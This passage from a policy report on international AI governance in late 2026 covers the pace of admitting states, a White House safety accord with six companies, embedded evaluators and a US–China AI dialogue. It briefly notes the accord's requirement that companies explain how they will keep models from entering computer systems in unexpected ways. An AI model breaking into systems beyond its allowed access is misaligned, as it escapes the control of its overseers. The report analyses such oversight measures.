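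None of these schedules is safe if AI starts to improve itself quickly. According to Boise State Public Radio, a recent report about Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development has raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to this point. Growing faster is also risky. All four managers in Weber's smaller study added people too quickly at first, and the group's minimum effort fell. The best evidence on speed comes from a public-good game in which slow growth did better than fast growth, but the difference could be due to chance. When outsiders' choices also affect the outcome, the harm from delay might easily outweigh that advantage. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, admitting one state a year is too slow, and the founders have to include all the capable developers from the start.

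### The accord and the dialogue

Besides the evaluators, two other agreements from the autumn of 2026 could serve as the start of a core club.

| | Members | What they agreed to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | First deadline on December 31 |
| **US–China dialogue** | The two governments | Warnings about serious AI incidents, exchange of testing practices | Launched in November, no limits on development |
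| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Inside access for outside assessors | METR at work in Anthropic, four pilots agreed at OpenAI |

The accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories pledged internal controls, audits and board oversight. Government officials met the companies on December 3 to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. The companies are also to announce by then how they will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

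The accord looks like a club, with named members and common deadlines. All six companies signed together, so it didn't grow from a pair. Its commitments are to better control of AI systems, which a company can achieve without slowing development. All six are American, so any Chinese developer is an outsider. The accord might still become the base for something stronger if the companies meet the deadlines and publish enough for others to see that they did. If a company missed a deadline and nobody mentioned it, current and prospective members would learn that the commitments are optional.

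The US–China dialogue includes the two countries that most plans put at the core. The two governments agreed to it in September, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on November 11 by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed. He said the countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

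Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, days after the new chip rules. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted closer coordination against AI safety risks. China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump still opposes any global regulation of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

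The US and China did reach one understanding that resembles a limit. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Other states can't join an unwritten promise or tell whether the two countries are keeping it. Writing it down and defining what would break it would be a small step, and would give the two countries their first limit on record.
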